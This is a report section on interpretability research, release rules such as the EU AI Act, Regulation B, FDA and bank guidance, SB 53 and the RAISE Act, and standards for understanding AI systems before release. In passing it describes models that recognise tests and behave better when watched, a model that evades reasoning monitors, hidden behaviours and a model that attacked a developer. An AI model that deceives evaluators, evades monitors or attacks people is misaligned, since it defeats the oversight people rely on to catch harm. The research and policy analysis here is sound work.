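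Training models to explain themselves has had mixed results. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour, and the models improved substantially. When the researchers trained two models on data about each other, each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own, so there was no sign that a model has special insight into itself. They also trained models to write full explanations, which helped weak AI models predict behaviour but misled strong ones with specific claims that were often wrong.

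An unfaithful account can still be useful to a monitor. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that written reasoning need not mirror the computation exactly, as long as it tends to reveal dangerous behaviour. Someone reading an agent's reasoning for signs of an attack can act on a stated plan without knowing whether the agent has listed all its reasons. But the absence of a stated plan is much weaker evidence that no plan exists.

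### From tiny networks to frontier models

The smallest systems have the most complete explanations. Researchers could write down the formula that the one-layer addition network computes and check it on every possible input.

In larger narrow systems, researchers have mostly extracted individual concepts. Barez and colleagues recount that early work on image networks found that the first layers respond to edges and deeper layers to more complex patterns. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that extracted new chess concepts from a model and taught them to human players. Elana Simon and James Zou applied sparse autoencoders to a protein model and found features that match known binding sites and structural motifs. Some features also pointed to labels missing from a protein database.

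These successes did not require understanding the whole model, and the findings could be checked outside it. Researchers can test whether a chess concept helps players solve positions, and biologists can look for a predicted binding site in the laboratory. A feature labelled "deception" in a language model has no equally clear test.

By mid-2024, researchers had applied sparse autoencoders to language models with billions of parameters, and they have since extracted millions of features from such models. A list of features still falls far short of explaining what the model will do with them. Orgad and colleagues add that many mechanistic studies examine how a model chooses a single next token, whereas real use involves long outputs. Outside researchers usually can't study the leading models because most methods need weights that companies keep private.

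### Whether inspection can be relied on

Neel Nanda, one of the researchers who decoded the small addition network, used to believe that interpretability could realistically provide highly reliable safeguards against deceptive AI. He now expects that neither interpretability nor behavioural testing will provide high reliability for systems far more capable than people without a major breakthrough.

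Nanda is more hopeful that inspection could show that a model is misaligned than that it could rule out deception, and he thinks evaluators can conclude little from finding nothing. One of his reasons is that current tools miss things, since a model can spread an important feature over many neurons and every tool leaves some activity unexplained. Models also seem to contain a long tail of messy special-case rules alongside their cleaner mechanisms. He guesses that deception would be in the cleaner mechanisms, but he isn't sure. It is also unclear how much of a model someone would have to understand to rule deception out, such as 90% or 99.99%. A sufficiently capable model might also learn to arrange its computations so that the tools cannot read them.

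He still wants developers to use interpretability as one layer of defence among several. The value of an imperfect layer depends on whether it fails on the same models as the others. Suppose behavioural tests miss 50% of deceptive models and inspection misses 60%. If their failures are independent, only 30% of deceptive models get past both. If inspection misses every model that the tests miss, 50% still get through and inspection adds nothing. Nobody has measured this overlap for real models.

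Potts (2025) is more optimistic in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists are willing to study, because networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. This responds to the objection that networks are too complex to understand. It is a good reason to keep trying, but it doesn't indicate when the work will succeed.

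Potts largely agrees with the sceptics on safety. He says he cannot yet point to a success story for interpretability there, and uses the sycophantic GPT-4o update as a counterexample. As far as the public knows, people noticed the problem in the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt, without help from mechanistic analysis. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely for now on a massive amount of adversarial testing. He would also invest seriously in interpretability, because he expects behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise.

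Orgad and colleagues think interpretability research mainly lacks the right measure of success. They would judge it by whether it leads someone to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. A method that claims to change a model's behaviour should also beat simple alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning. Few studies are currently designed this way. Even at a 2025 workshop devoted to actionable interpretability, at least one reviewer complained that the paper was not actionable enough for 21.8% of submissions.

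This standard would help to settle the dispute because it replaces a general question about understanding with a record of whether decisions turned out well. A convincing entry would be a case where inspection revealed a serious fault in an unmodified model before behavioural tests did. OpenAI's "toxic persona" feature came close. It became more active before misbehaviour appeared in tests, but the researchers had caused the fault themselves and knew what it looked like.

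Orgad and colleagues also make the stronger claim that nobody can fully establish a model's alignment without interpretability, because alignment concerns what the model is optimising for, which cannot be determined from outputs alone. This claim is compatible with Nanda's view that inspection is unreliable. If both are right, nobody could fully establish that a highly capable model is aligned, and developers would have to use weaker evidence to decide whether to release it.

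## What laws, regulators and AI companies require before release

None of the laws and official guidance described below requires a company to know how a neural network computes its outputs before releasing it. Some rules require an organisation to explain a decision to the person it affects, or to give staff enough information to judge an output. Others require a developer to test a model, document it and manage its risks.

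### Reasons for a refused borrower

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a United States lender that turns down a loan application must be able to give the applicant the specific principal reasons. Telling applicants that they missed the required score is not enough. According to the rule's official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

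The reasons for a denial are easy to identify in the credit-scoring model because each fact adds or subtracts a known number of points. One method in the commentary compares the applicant, factor by factor, with people who scored at or just above the pass mark. If an applicant got 40 points fewer than they did for late payments, 25 fewer for high card balances and 10 fewer for a short credit history, the letter would list those reasons in that order. In a neural network the factors interact, so the lender would have to estimate their influence by feature attribution. Regulation B does not forbid such a model, but the lender must give the actual reasons for the decision, and an applicant cannot check whether an estimate is correct.

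Borrowers in the European Union have a similar right under data-protection law. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the case that people in this position can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Giving the customer a complex formula would not be enough, but explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. A bank with an opaque model might therefore fulfil this duty by rerunning the model with altered inputs, whereas publishing a whole regression could still fall short.

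Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The organisation that uses the system (the "deployer"), such as a bank, must provide the explanation. The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, but only if the system is on the Act's list of high-risk uses in Annex III. The list includes credit assessment but not reading X-rays, because the Act treats medical AI as high-risk through product-safety law instead. If an X-ray classifier misses a tumour, the patient therefore has no right to an explanation under Article 86, although the stakes may be far higher than in a refused loan.

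It is unclear when borrowers can start to use this right. The July 2026 amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable in *Article 113* to postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, but not the chapter that contains Article 86. Article 86 has therefore applied since 2 August 2026, but the right depends on a high-risk classification, so it is hard for borrowers to invoke before the classification rules apply to credit on 2 December 2027.

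BEUC, the European consumer organisation, campaigned for Article 86. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), it argues that people cannot challenge an unfair, discriminatory or wrong decision if they cannot see why it went against them. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, calls the right to explanation welcome but unlikely to have much practical effect, because it covers only high-risk systems and overlaps with the older right in data-protection law.

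### Information for the people who use a system

The Act also protects people indirectly, by requiring that the staff who use a high-risk system can understand it. Article 13 requires providers to make the system's operation "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Providers must supply instructions that give the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances likely to reduce that accuracy and the foreseeable risks. The instructions must also include information that helps to explain an output, but only "where applicable".

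Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. The article mentions available interpretation tools as one aid to reading an output, so the maker of an opaque X-ray classifier could comply with good documentation, a clear display and accuracy figures for different scanners. Hospitals would have learned more about the pneumonia detectors described earlier from such figures than from a saliency map for each scan.

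The amendment postponed these duties too. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, they will begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, including credit. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, they will begin on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, attribute the delay to late technical standards and the late setup of national authorities. They also allow the Commission to relax a duty where product-safety law already gives equivalent protection, which could eventually affect the classifier.

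The standards are still late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, lists one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Until others appear, developers have no agreed technical meaning for "sufficiently transparent". In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that delay was the wrong remedy, because the amendment gave developers more time without fixing this.

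American medical regulation differs in making explanation a condition for exemption from oversight. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but Congress has exempted some software that advises clinicians. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance issued in January, lists four criteria for the exemption. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work from medical information such as records and guidelines, and it must support a professional's decision without replacing their judgement. Fourth, the professional must be able to independently review the basis of each recommendation.

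The FDA recommends that developers explain this "basis" by identifying the inputs, describing in plain language the general method and the data behind it, reporting the results of validation studies, and flagging missing or unexpected information about the patient. The recommendation applies however complex the software is, and whether or not it is proprietary. The FDA does not use "basis" to mean the model's computation, so a clinician could have all this information and still not know how the model weighs one symptom against another. The FDA also says it helps to see how the logic was applied to the patient, for example by matching the patient's data to the criteria in a practice guideline.

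The FDA also considers software for urgent decisions to fail the last criterion, because a clinician is unlikely to have time for the review. Software that predicts a heart attack or stroke within the next 24 hours remains a device, while similar software that estimates longer-term risk may not. A sepsis alert would probably fail for the same reason, even if its formula were very short.

The X-ray classifier fails the first criterion because it analyses an image, so it remains a device however interpretable its developer makes it. By contrast, the FDA lists discharge papers among the patient summaries that can fall outside device regulation. One of its examples is software that gathers medication needs and follow-up instructions to help a clinician assemble those papers. A vendor could therefore sell a fine-tuned language model for discharge summaries without FDA review, as long as the model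 meets all four criteria. The natural way to show the basis for a summary is to link each dose and instruction to its source in the patient's record. The clinician can then check the dose without knowing how the network works.

For software that still counts as a device, the regulator relies mainly on evidence of performance, but little public evidence shows how devices perform after approval. The review that Konrad and colleagues cite found a prospective study after release for only 62 of 692 AI devices. Some manufacturers may have monitored their devices without reporting it, but a hospital choosing a classifier cannot rely on results it has not seen. The sepsis model shows how much a local evaluation can change estimates of a model's performance.

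### Validating models in banks and aircraft

Banks also have to satisfy their supervisors that a model is sound. On 17 April 2026, the three main US bank regulators replaced guidance from 2011. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), describes three parts of validation: checking that the model's design makes sense, comparing its outputs with what later happened, and monitoring it as conditions change. Under the guidance, people with enough independence and standing to force changes should critically review the model.

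The guidance mentions interpretability once, under the first part. The regulators write that it may be important to evaluate the theory behind the design of some models, while for others "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical. A bank with a neural network can therefore compare it with a simpler model instead of interpreting it. The guidance is aimed mostly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not enforceable, but supervisors can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor model management.

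A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves banks to work out suitable controls themselves. The guidance therefore covers validation of a bank's credit-scoring regression, the easiest of the four systems to understand, but not of its general agent. The three regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use of generative and agentic AI, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of them, the OCC. The bulletin also withdrew 1997 guidance on how to examine credit-scoring models.

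Aviation regulators come closer than any of these to specifying different kinds of understanding for different people. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a second edition of its machine learning guidance, which covers systems that assist a human or work in a team with one. Pilots and controllers need explanations during operation, in time to act, while engineers and accident investigators need separate explanations that they can spend weeks studying. EASA pairs both with what it calls learning assurance, a documented process in which developers define the conditions the system will work in, show that the training data cover them and verify the trained model against its requirements.

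The agency's guidance is not binding, but in November 2025 the agency proposed turning the approach into formal specifications, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* requires future aviation rules on AI safety components to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account. A collision-avoidance network like the one Katz and colleagues verified would suit this approach, because its conditions can be written as ranges of distance, angle and speed. The explanations EASA asks for would still be a separate task, because the proof does not explain why the network advises a left turn.

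### Testing duties for general-purpose models

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models in a separate chapter, which the July amendment did not postpone. Article 53 requires providers of these models to keep technical documentation for regulators, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. They must also give companies that build on the model "a good understanding" of its capabilities and limitations. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless their models pose systemic risk.

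This shows what the model can do, but not how it does it. The Act comes closest to addressing the model's internals in Annex XI, which lists what the documentation must contain. Developers must describe what the model is designed to optimise for and "the relevance of the different parameters, as applicable". For a logistic regression, that could mean the weight on each input. Nobody can state the relevance of each of a language model's billions of weights, so the phrase can hardly require developers to explain every one.

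The EU AI Act places heavier duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which it presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents, and to protect the model against theft and intrusion. It does not require them to examine or explain the model's internal computations.

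Most providers show compliance by following a Code of Practice. Its safety chapter, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists the four risks that these providers must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, they must work out how harm could occur and then gather evidence from model evaluations and other sources.

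Companies that sign the Code also undertake to minimise "model deception during model evaluation". Evaluators may not be able to resolve this problem, known as evaluation awareness, from outputs alone. Yet the example measures that the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes from the Code all make testing more intensive, through more computing time, better tools, fine-tuning and different prompts. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, but an evaluator can do it without understanding them.

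The Code could still come to require companies to inspect a model's internals, even without an amendment. Signatories accept that they will often have to use methods that are at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. If probes became the best-established way to catch a model that deliberately underperforms, a company that ignored them would find it hard to claim that its evaluation was state of the art. A regulator would struggle to make that argument on present evidence, because the best tools in *AuditBench* did not use the model's internals.

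The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* lists powers that include requests for information, access to models and recalls. The Commission can seek access through an interface or other technical means, including the source code, so it could in principle commission an inspection of a model's internals even though the developer has no duty to perform one. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

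California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, leaves more to companies. It has applied since January 2026, and its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a report with each new model, as well as a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer outside of testing to get around controls, in a way that raises catastrophic risk.

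SB 53 requires companies to follow the framework they publish, but it does not require them to inspect their models' internals. A company that promised in its framework to do so before each release would therefore have a legal duty to carry out the inspection and could face a penalty whenever it skipped one. This gives companies a reason to keep such promises vague.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, defends the law's flexibility by citing what it calls an evidence dilemma. If legislators act too early, they may entrench ineffective rules, but if they wait, they leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws by trusting companies to design their own safeguards while the state verifies their claims. The report also recommends that California strengthen its capacity for outside evaluation, without which the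 state's verification would be weak.

New York and Illinois have adopted similar rules. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on published safety frameworks and incident reports, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Like SB 53, it does not require developers to explain how a model reaches its outputs.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic would go further than any of these laws. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlines legislation with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators stationed inside companies and a government power to block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Evaluators inside a company could study a model's internals more easily than outsiders can, but the outline does not require a particular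 degree of understanding before release. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios.

### What companies inspect before release

AI companies publish a system card or similar report with most major models, and Anthropic's contain the best-known internal inspections. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, its researchers looked for features that had become more active during training, and found some connected with fake or suspicious situations. When they suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, it misbehaved more often in some tests, which suggests that part of its good conduct depended on recognising a test. Anthropic still judged the model better aligned than its predecessors and released it.

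This is a good use of interpretability because evaluators cannot easily remove a model's suspicion by rewriting the test. However, suppressing a representation can have side effects, so a change in behaviour does not prove that suspicion was the only cause. Similar tools added nothing in Karvonen and colleagues' experiment, and Anthropic's audits gave no warning of misconduct as severe as Mythos 5's. Anthropic, the company that has invested most visibly in these methods, has therefore not shown that they make its releases safe.

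OpenAI has relied more on the model's written reasoning. Its monitor for signs of deception in that reasoning flagged 2.1% of responses from GPT-5, released in August 2025, and 4.8% from the earlier o3. Reading a model's reasoning takes less work than decoding its activations, but it works only as long as the reasoning remains informative. Whether it will is less certain now that OpenAI has found GPT-6.2 Astra better at evading such monitors in some tests.

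Google DeepMind recognised this limit in its Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025. It proposed automated monitoring of a model's explicit reasoning as an initial safeguard against a model that tries to undermine human control. If a model could reason effectively in ways that people cannot monitor, the company expected to need another safeguard, which it left to further research. The company's pre-release tests measured situational awareness and stealth, the abilities a model would need to get around oversight.

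The 2025 safety frameworks of all three companies set thresholds of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. Each company tested its models against these thresholds, and a model that reached one needed stronger safeguards before release. None of the thresholds depended on an interpretability result. Anthropic was still making this type of judgement in November 2026, when it concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher threshold for biological risk. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

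Companies sometimes hold models back. Amodei announced in November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. A company can measure how often such a filter succeeds on harmful requests and set a standard for it. No comparable standard yet exists for understanding a model well enough to release it, so a company that required this would have to define it for itself.

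### Where the duties fall

The rules seem to require explanations for narrow systems in high-stakes uses and testing for the broadest models. The table shows the requirements as of December 2026.

| Rule or guidance | Applies to | Status | Understanding it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | Credit decisions | In force | Principal reasons for a refusal |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions about people in most uses listed in Annex III | Applies, but the classification it needs is postponed | AI's role and the decision's main elements |
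| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | High-risk systems | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Enough to interpret, override and stop |
| FDA guidance | Advice to clinicians | Final, not binding | Basis of a recommendation, as a condition of exemption |
| US bank guidance | Statistical models, not generative AI | Final, not binding | Soundness of the design |
| EASA guidance | Machine learning in aviation | Not binding, formal rules in preparation | Separate explanations for crews and for engineers |
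| AI Act, Articles 53 and 55 | General-purpose models | In force | Capabilities, limitations and risks |
| SB 53 | Largest AI developers | In force | Whatever the company's framework promises |
| RAISE Act | Largest AI developers | From January 2027 | Whatever the company's framework promises |

This pattern arises because most explanation duties depend on what a system is used for, not on how narrow it is. If a bank used a general-purpose language model to decide loan applications, a rejected American applicant would be entitled to the same specific reasons as if a narrow model had been used, and the AI Act would treat the system as high-risk once its rules for such systems apply. The model's developer would still have to meet its own testing and documentation duties, so the same model can fall under both sets of rules, with different parties responsible for each.

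The law also does not require every narrow high-stakes system to be explained to the person it affects. The X-ray patient has no right to an explanation under Article 86, and nobody has to explain a collision-avoidance network to passengers. The strongest rights all apply when an organisation decides something about an individual. This fits the reason BEUC gives for such rights, which is that people need to be able to contest a decision. A borrower can correct a wrongly recorded late payment, and a court can order a lender to reconsider.

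This reason applies poorly to the general agent, because much of the harm the agent could do involves no decision about a person that anyone could appeal. The software developer whom Mythos 5 attacked needed someone to prevent the attack, and an explanation afterwards of "the main elements of the decision" would have been of little use. For harms like this, a law about release has to give somebody a duty towards people the AI developer cannot identify in advance. Testing duties do this to the extent that the tests work.

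Technical feasibility is the other reason. Legislators could demand reasons for a credit decision because lenders already had models that supplied them. The European drafters softened duties that might apply to opaque networks with phrases such as "where applicable" and "when technically feasible". In 2025, Amodei opposed a legal duty to inspect frontier models because nobody knew what such a law should require. The auditing results since then mostly support him. If a law required developers to search for hidden objectives, a company could use a weak tool, find nothing and report no problems.

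Feasibility is a less convincing reason to leave broad models out of guidance altogether, as US bank regulators did in a footnote. A bank can still compare a language model's outputs with outcomes, have the model reviewed independently and limit untested uses, and these checks matter more when a system is harder to interpret. Banks can apply these principles voluntarily, but they get less official advice on broad models than on models that are better understood.

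Orgad and colleagues hold that outputs alone cannot fully establish what a model is optimising for. If they are right, a developer could comply fully with Article 55, SB 53 and the RAISE Act and still not know whether its model was aligned. Raposo, by contrast, thinks the law already demands too much, at least of high-risk systems. Both views can be right, since lawmakers may require more paperwork than a well-tested credit formula needs and less evidence about a general agent than its risks would justify.

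Duties to explain decisions also have a weakness when they apply to general-purpose models. A bank that used a language model to refuse loans could have it write each applicant a clear and meaningful letter, but the letter might omit what had determined the decision, as models' explanations did in the experiments with planted hints. Article 86 contains no test of whether an explanation is faithful to the computation. The bank could check the letter by changing the fact it gives as the reason, such as a short credit history, and running the model again several times.

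## Proposed standards of adequate understanding, applied to four systems

No law yet defines how well a company must understand a model before releasing it, but several researchers and one chief executive have proposed standards. These lead to much the same decision for the X-ray classifier, the credit model and, with one exception, the discharge-summary writer, but to different decisions for the general agent.

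### Six proposals

Konrad and colleagues would have organisations that deploy AI report a profile called Verification Coverage. It describes one use of a system, not the underlying model in general. Each of its six components scores 1 if it is present and sufficiently documented, and 0 otherwise:

- Domain coverage: the share of real requests that fall within the authorised use, according to usage logs.
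- Verifier strength: whether someone or something can check each output, and how good the checkers are.
- Monitoring maturity: a statistically valid plan for noticing failures and drift after release.
- Accountability clarity: a named party who is responsible.
- Contestability: a way for affected people to get reasons and appeal, with records of how long appeals take and how they end.
- Revocation readiness: written triggers for withdrawing the system, and a named person who must act on them.

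The overall score is the lowest of the six:

VC = min(*v*₁, …, *v*₆)

A single score of zero therefore blocks the deployment, and even six scores of one only permit an institution to consider it. Konrad and colleagues allow a weighted average alongside the profile but not in place of it. Evidence from inside the model can support some of the scores, but no component requires it.

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) borrows its approach from industries such as nuclear power, where reactor designers must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. It proposes that the developer of a highly capable AI system should have to convince a regulator that each kind of disaster is sufficiently unlikely. Its example limits are 1 in 100,000 for a widespread loss of control over AI and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. The paper does not specify the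 period these figures cover, so a regulator would have to set one.

Testing alone could not confirm that a system meets such a limit. Suppose people use a model a billion times, and each use has the same independent chance of causing a catastrophe. To keep the total risk below 1 in 100,000, that chance must be below 1 in 100 trillion. By the 3/*n* rule, evaluators would need about 300 trillion tests without a catastrophe.

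Wasil and colleagues suggest two tests of whether developers understand a model's internals. In one, developers predict how the model will behave in new situations. In the other, they receive perhaps 100 models that behave identically on a chosen set of inputs. An unknown number of these follow instructions only when their inputs suggest that someone is watching, and the developers must identify them by inspection. The second test needs many models to be convincing. Classifying ten models without error would show with 95% confidence only that developers are right at least 74% of the time. To show at the same confidence that they are right at least 99% of the time, they would need to classify about 300 without error.

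*Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (Hubinger, 2023) proposes evaluating the developer instead of the finished model. The developer would have to show that it knows what kind of model its training produced, and why. Hubinger worries that a deceptive model could pass behavioural tests of its motives. If passing those tests were treated as proof of safety, developers would have little reason to do more. He accepts behavioural tests of abilities, a position he repeats in *When can we trust model evaluations?*, because a model would struggle to hide an ability while developers were fine-tuning it to use that ability.

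Under Hubinger's proposal, the more a model can do, the better its developer would have to understand it. Any method of gaining that understanding would count, not only mechanistic interpretability, if it was good enough to catch dangerous failures. He was not sure that anyone had yet understood a model that well.

Amodei wrote in 2025 that Anthropic aimed to reach, by 2027, the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". He compares this to a medical scan that developers would repeat after each attempt to fix a fault. He allowed five to ten years for a sophisticated and reliable scan of even very advanced AI. Anthropic had by then found more than 30 million features in a medium-sized model, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. If so, Anthropic had found at most about 3% of the concepts in the medium-sized model.

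Public results are well short of the 2027 goal. In the AuditBench experiments, the best tools found a hidden behaviour only slightly more than half the time, and those tools did not use the model's internals. Inspection methods are still improving. For example, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a better way to read the intermediate concepts a model uses in its reasoning.

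But Anthropic's interpretability team no longer focuses mainly on understanding models completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misaligned reasoning that a model does not write down. Catching such reasoning has become more urgent because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Google DeepMind's team describes a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). These decisions do not rule out Amodei's goal, because a tool might detect most problems without anyone fully understanding the model.

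*Requirements on Interpretation Tools for AI Systems* (2025) sets standards for these tools on the grounds that they are often uncertain statistical estimates. A company that recommends a tool would have to state the tool's purpose, what its output means, how the output serves that purpose, and what assumptions the tool relies on. It would also have to provide evidence of accuracy, instructions that include how to act on a result, and an assessment of what could happen if the tool fails. For example, if a tool's 95% confidence intervals for a model's outputs contained the true value for only 880 of 1,000 test inputs, the company would have to fix the tool or report the figure as 88%.

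Barez and colleagues identify four purposes for which people most need mechanistic methods: finding intentions that a model's outputs don't reveal, explaining how the model produces a behaviour, verifying that it lacks an ability, and guaranteeing safety on inputs unlike those tested. If a release decision depends on one of these purposes, behavioural tests are unlikely to be enough, though Barez and colleagues do not offer the list as a rule for release.

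### The X-ray classifier

A hospital needs to know how accurate the classifier is on its own patients and scanners, and whether that accuracy depends on irrelevant clues such as a metal token in the corner of the film. It can find out by testing the classifier on local scans and on scans from other hospitals. The classifier produces only 14 probabilities, so nobody needs to search it for hidden intentions or dangerous abilities. A guarantee of accuracy on unfamiliar scans would be useful, but the hospital can instead repeat the test whenever it changes its scanners.

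If the vendor recommends saliency maps for spotting irrelevant clues, it should show that they work. It could train some copies of the classifier to rely on the token and others to ignore it, then count how often radiologists can use the maps to tell the copies apart.

The table shows a Verification Coverage profile for an imaginary hospital.

| Component | Evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Domain coverage | 98% of requests are adult chest X-rays, the authorised use | 1 |
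| Verifier strength | A radiologist with a measured error rate reads every film | 1 |
| Monitoring maturity | Nobody compares the classifier's findings with later diagnoses | 0 |
| Accountability clarity | The head of radiology is responsible for the system | 1 |
| Contestability | Patients can request a second reading, and the hospital records the results | 1 |
| Revocation readiness | The head of radiology must switch it off within a day if it misses 15% of confirmed cases in a month | 1 |

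Five of the six components pass, and monitoring is missing. The average score is a respectable 0.83, but the hospital may not use the classifier because the lowest score is zero. Missing monitoring is a realistic fault, since Konrad and colleagues rate it as the weakest part of American medical regulation.

The hospital can correct this without learning anything about the network. Suppose the classifier normally misses 10% of confirmed cases, and staff check 200 such cases a month. The hospital withdraws the classifier if it misses 15%, or 30 cases. With the normal miss rate, chance alone would cause that many misses in fewer than 2% of months. If the true miss rate rose to 20%, a month's check would detect the problem about 97% of the time. Until the hospital has such a plan, it can run the classifier and record its outputs without showing them to radiologists.

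The example also shows a weakness in the scoring. The hospital's rule for switching the classifier off scores 1 because it is in writing, although the hospital lacked the monitoring needed to apply it. Konrad and colleagues also set no minimum for domain coverage, so someone has to decide whether 98% is enough.

### The credit-scoring model

The bank can easily show that it understands how its model computes a score, because staff can work out any applicant's score with a calculator and need no separate tool to interpret the formula. They still need to know whether the scores predict repayment for current applicants.

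The bank can answer only part of this question from repayment records, because it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. It could find out by making small loans to a random sample of applicants who scored just below the pass mark. If the model predicted that 120 of 1,000 such borrowers would default and only 80 did, the pass mark would be too strict, since chance alone would rarely shift the number by more than about 20.

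Konrad and colleagues rate American credit regulation highly for giving applicants reasons and a way to correct mistakes, but poorly for monitoring. The public usually cannot see whether a bank's model is becoming less accurate, how often appeals succeed, or what would make the bank withdraw the model. Even a completely readable model could therefore fail Verification Coverage for the same reason as the opaque X-ray classifier. If the bank lacks repayment evidence for some kinds of applicant, its staff should decide those cases without relying on the score.

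### The discharge-summary writer

A hospital considering this system needs to know how often its drafts contain harmful errors and how many of those errors clinicians catch. Suppose 2% of 50,000 drafts a year contain a wrong dose, and clinicians correct 80% of those errors. Then 200 of the 1,000 wrong doses reach patients. If clinicians become used to good drafts and correct only half the errors, 500 reach patients, although the model has not changed.

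The hospital can measure both rates before launch by running the system on old records and planting errors in some of the drafts that clinicians review. It should test for omissions separately, because links to the patient's record help a clinician find a wrong dose, but a missing allergy warning has no link to check.

The hospital also has to repeat the evaluation when the vendor updates the model because, as Barez and colleagues point out, results may no longer hold once the weights change. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a practical way to check a new version. Developers run it on a representative sample of conversations from real use, look for new kinds of misbehaviour and estimate how common each will be. Because the conversations are real, they contain few clues that the model is being tested. The hospital could do the same with last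 month's patient records.

The hospital does not need to inspect the model's internals if it has this evidence and a clinician signs every summary. If it lacks the evidence, clinicians should keep writing the summaries themselves.

### The general agent

Before giving the agent open-ended tasks, an operator needs to know what it can do, how it behaves on unfamiliar tasks, and whether it would act against people's interests if it expected nobody to notice. All four purposes that Barez and colleagues list apply, although explaining the cause of a behaviour may be necessary only after something goes wrong.

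Developers can get some evidence about abilities and common failures. They can fine-tune the model to bring out hidden abilities and simulate its use before release. Simulation is harder for an agent than for a chatbot because evaluators have to imitate the websites the agent visits and the people it contacts. Records of past use also leave out tasks that users will invent later.

Evaluators can partly check whether their tests look artificial. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model says it is being tested during safety evaluations with how often it says so in real use. A much higher rate in evaluations suggests that the model may behave differently after release. The report acknowledges that a low rate proves little, because a model can recognise a test without saying so.

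Evidence about a model's hidden intentions is not yet good enough. Researchers have had impressive results with probes on models they deliberately corrupted, but nobody has shown that inspection can reliably distinguish a trustworthy version of a leading model from a deceptive one when both produce the same outputs.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, comes closest to making an affirmative case for current models. It concludes that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely in the models it covers. The company bases this on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and an assessment of their alignment. Taken alone, each line of evidence leads it to rate such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they could justify "very unlikely", but only if they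 would not all fail for the same reason. A fault that every Anthropic model had inherited from a shared training method could make several of these lines of evidence misleading at once.

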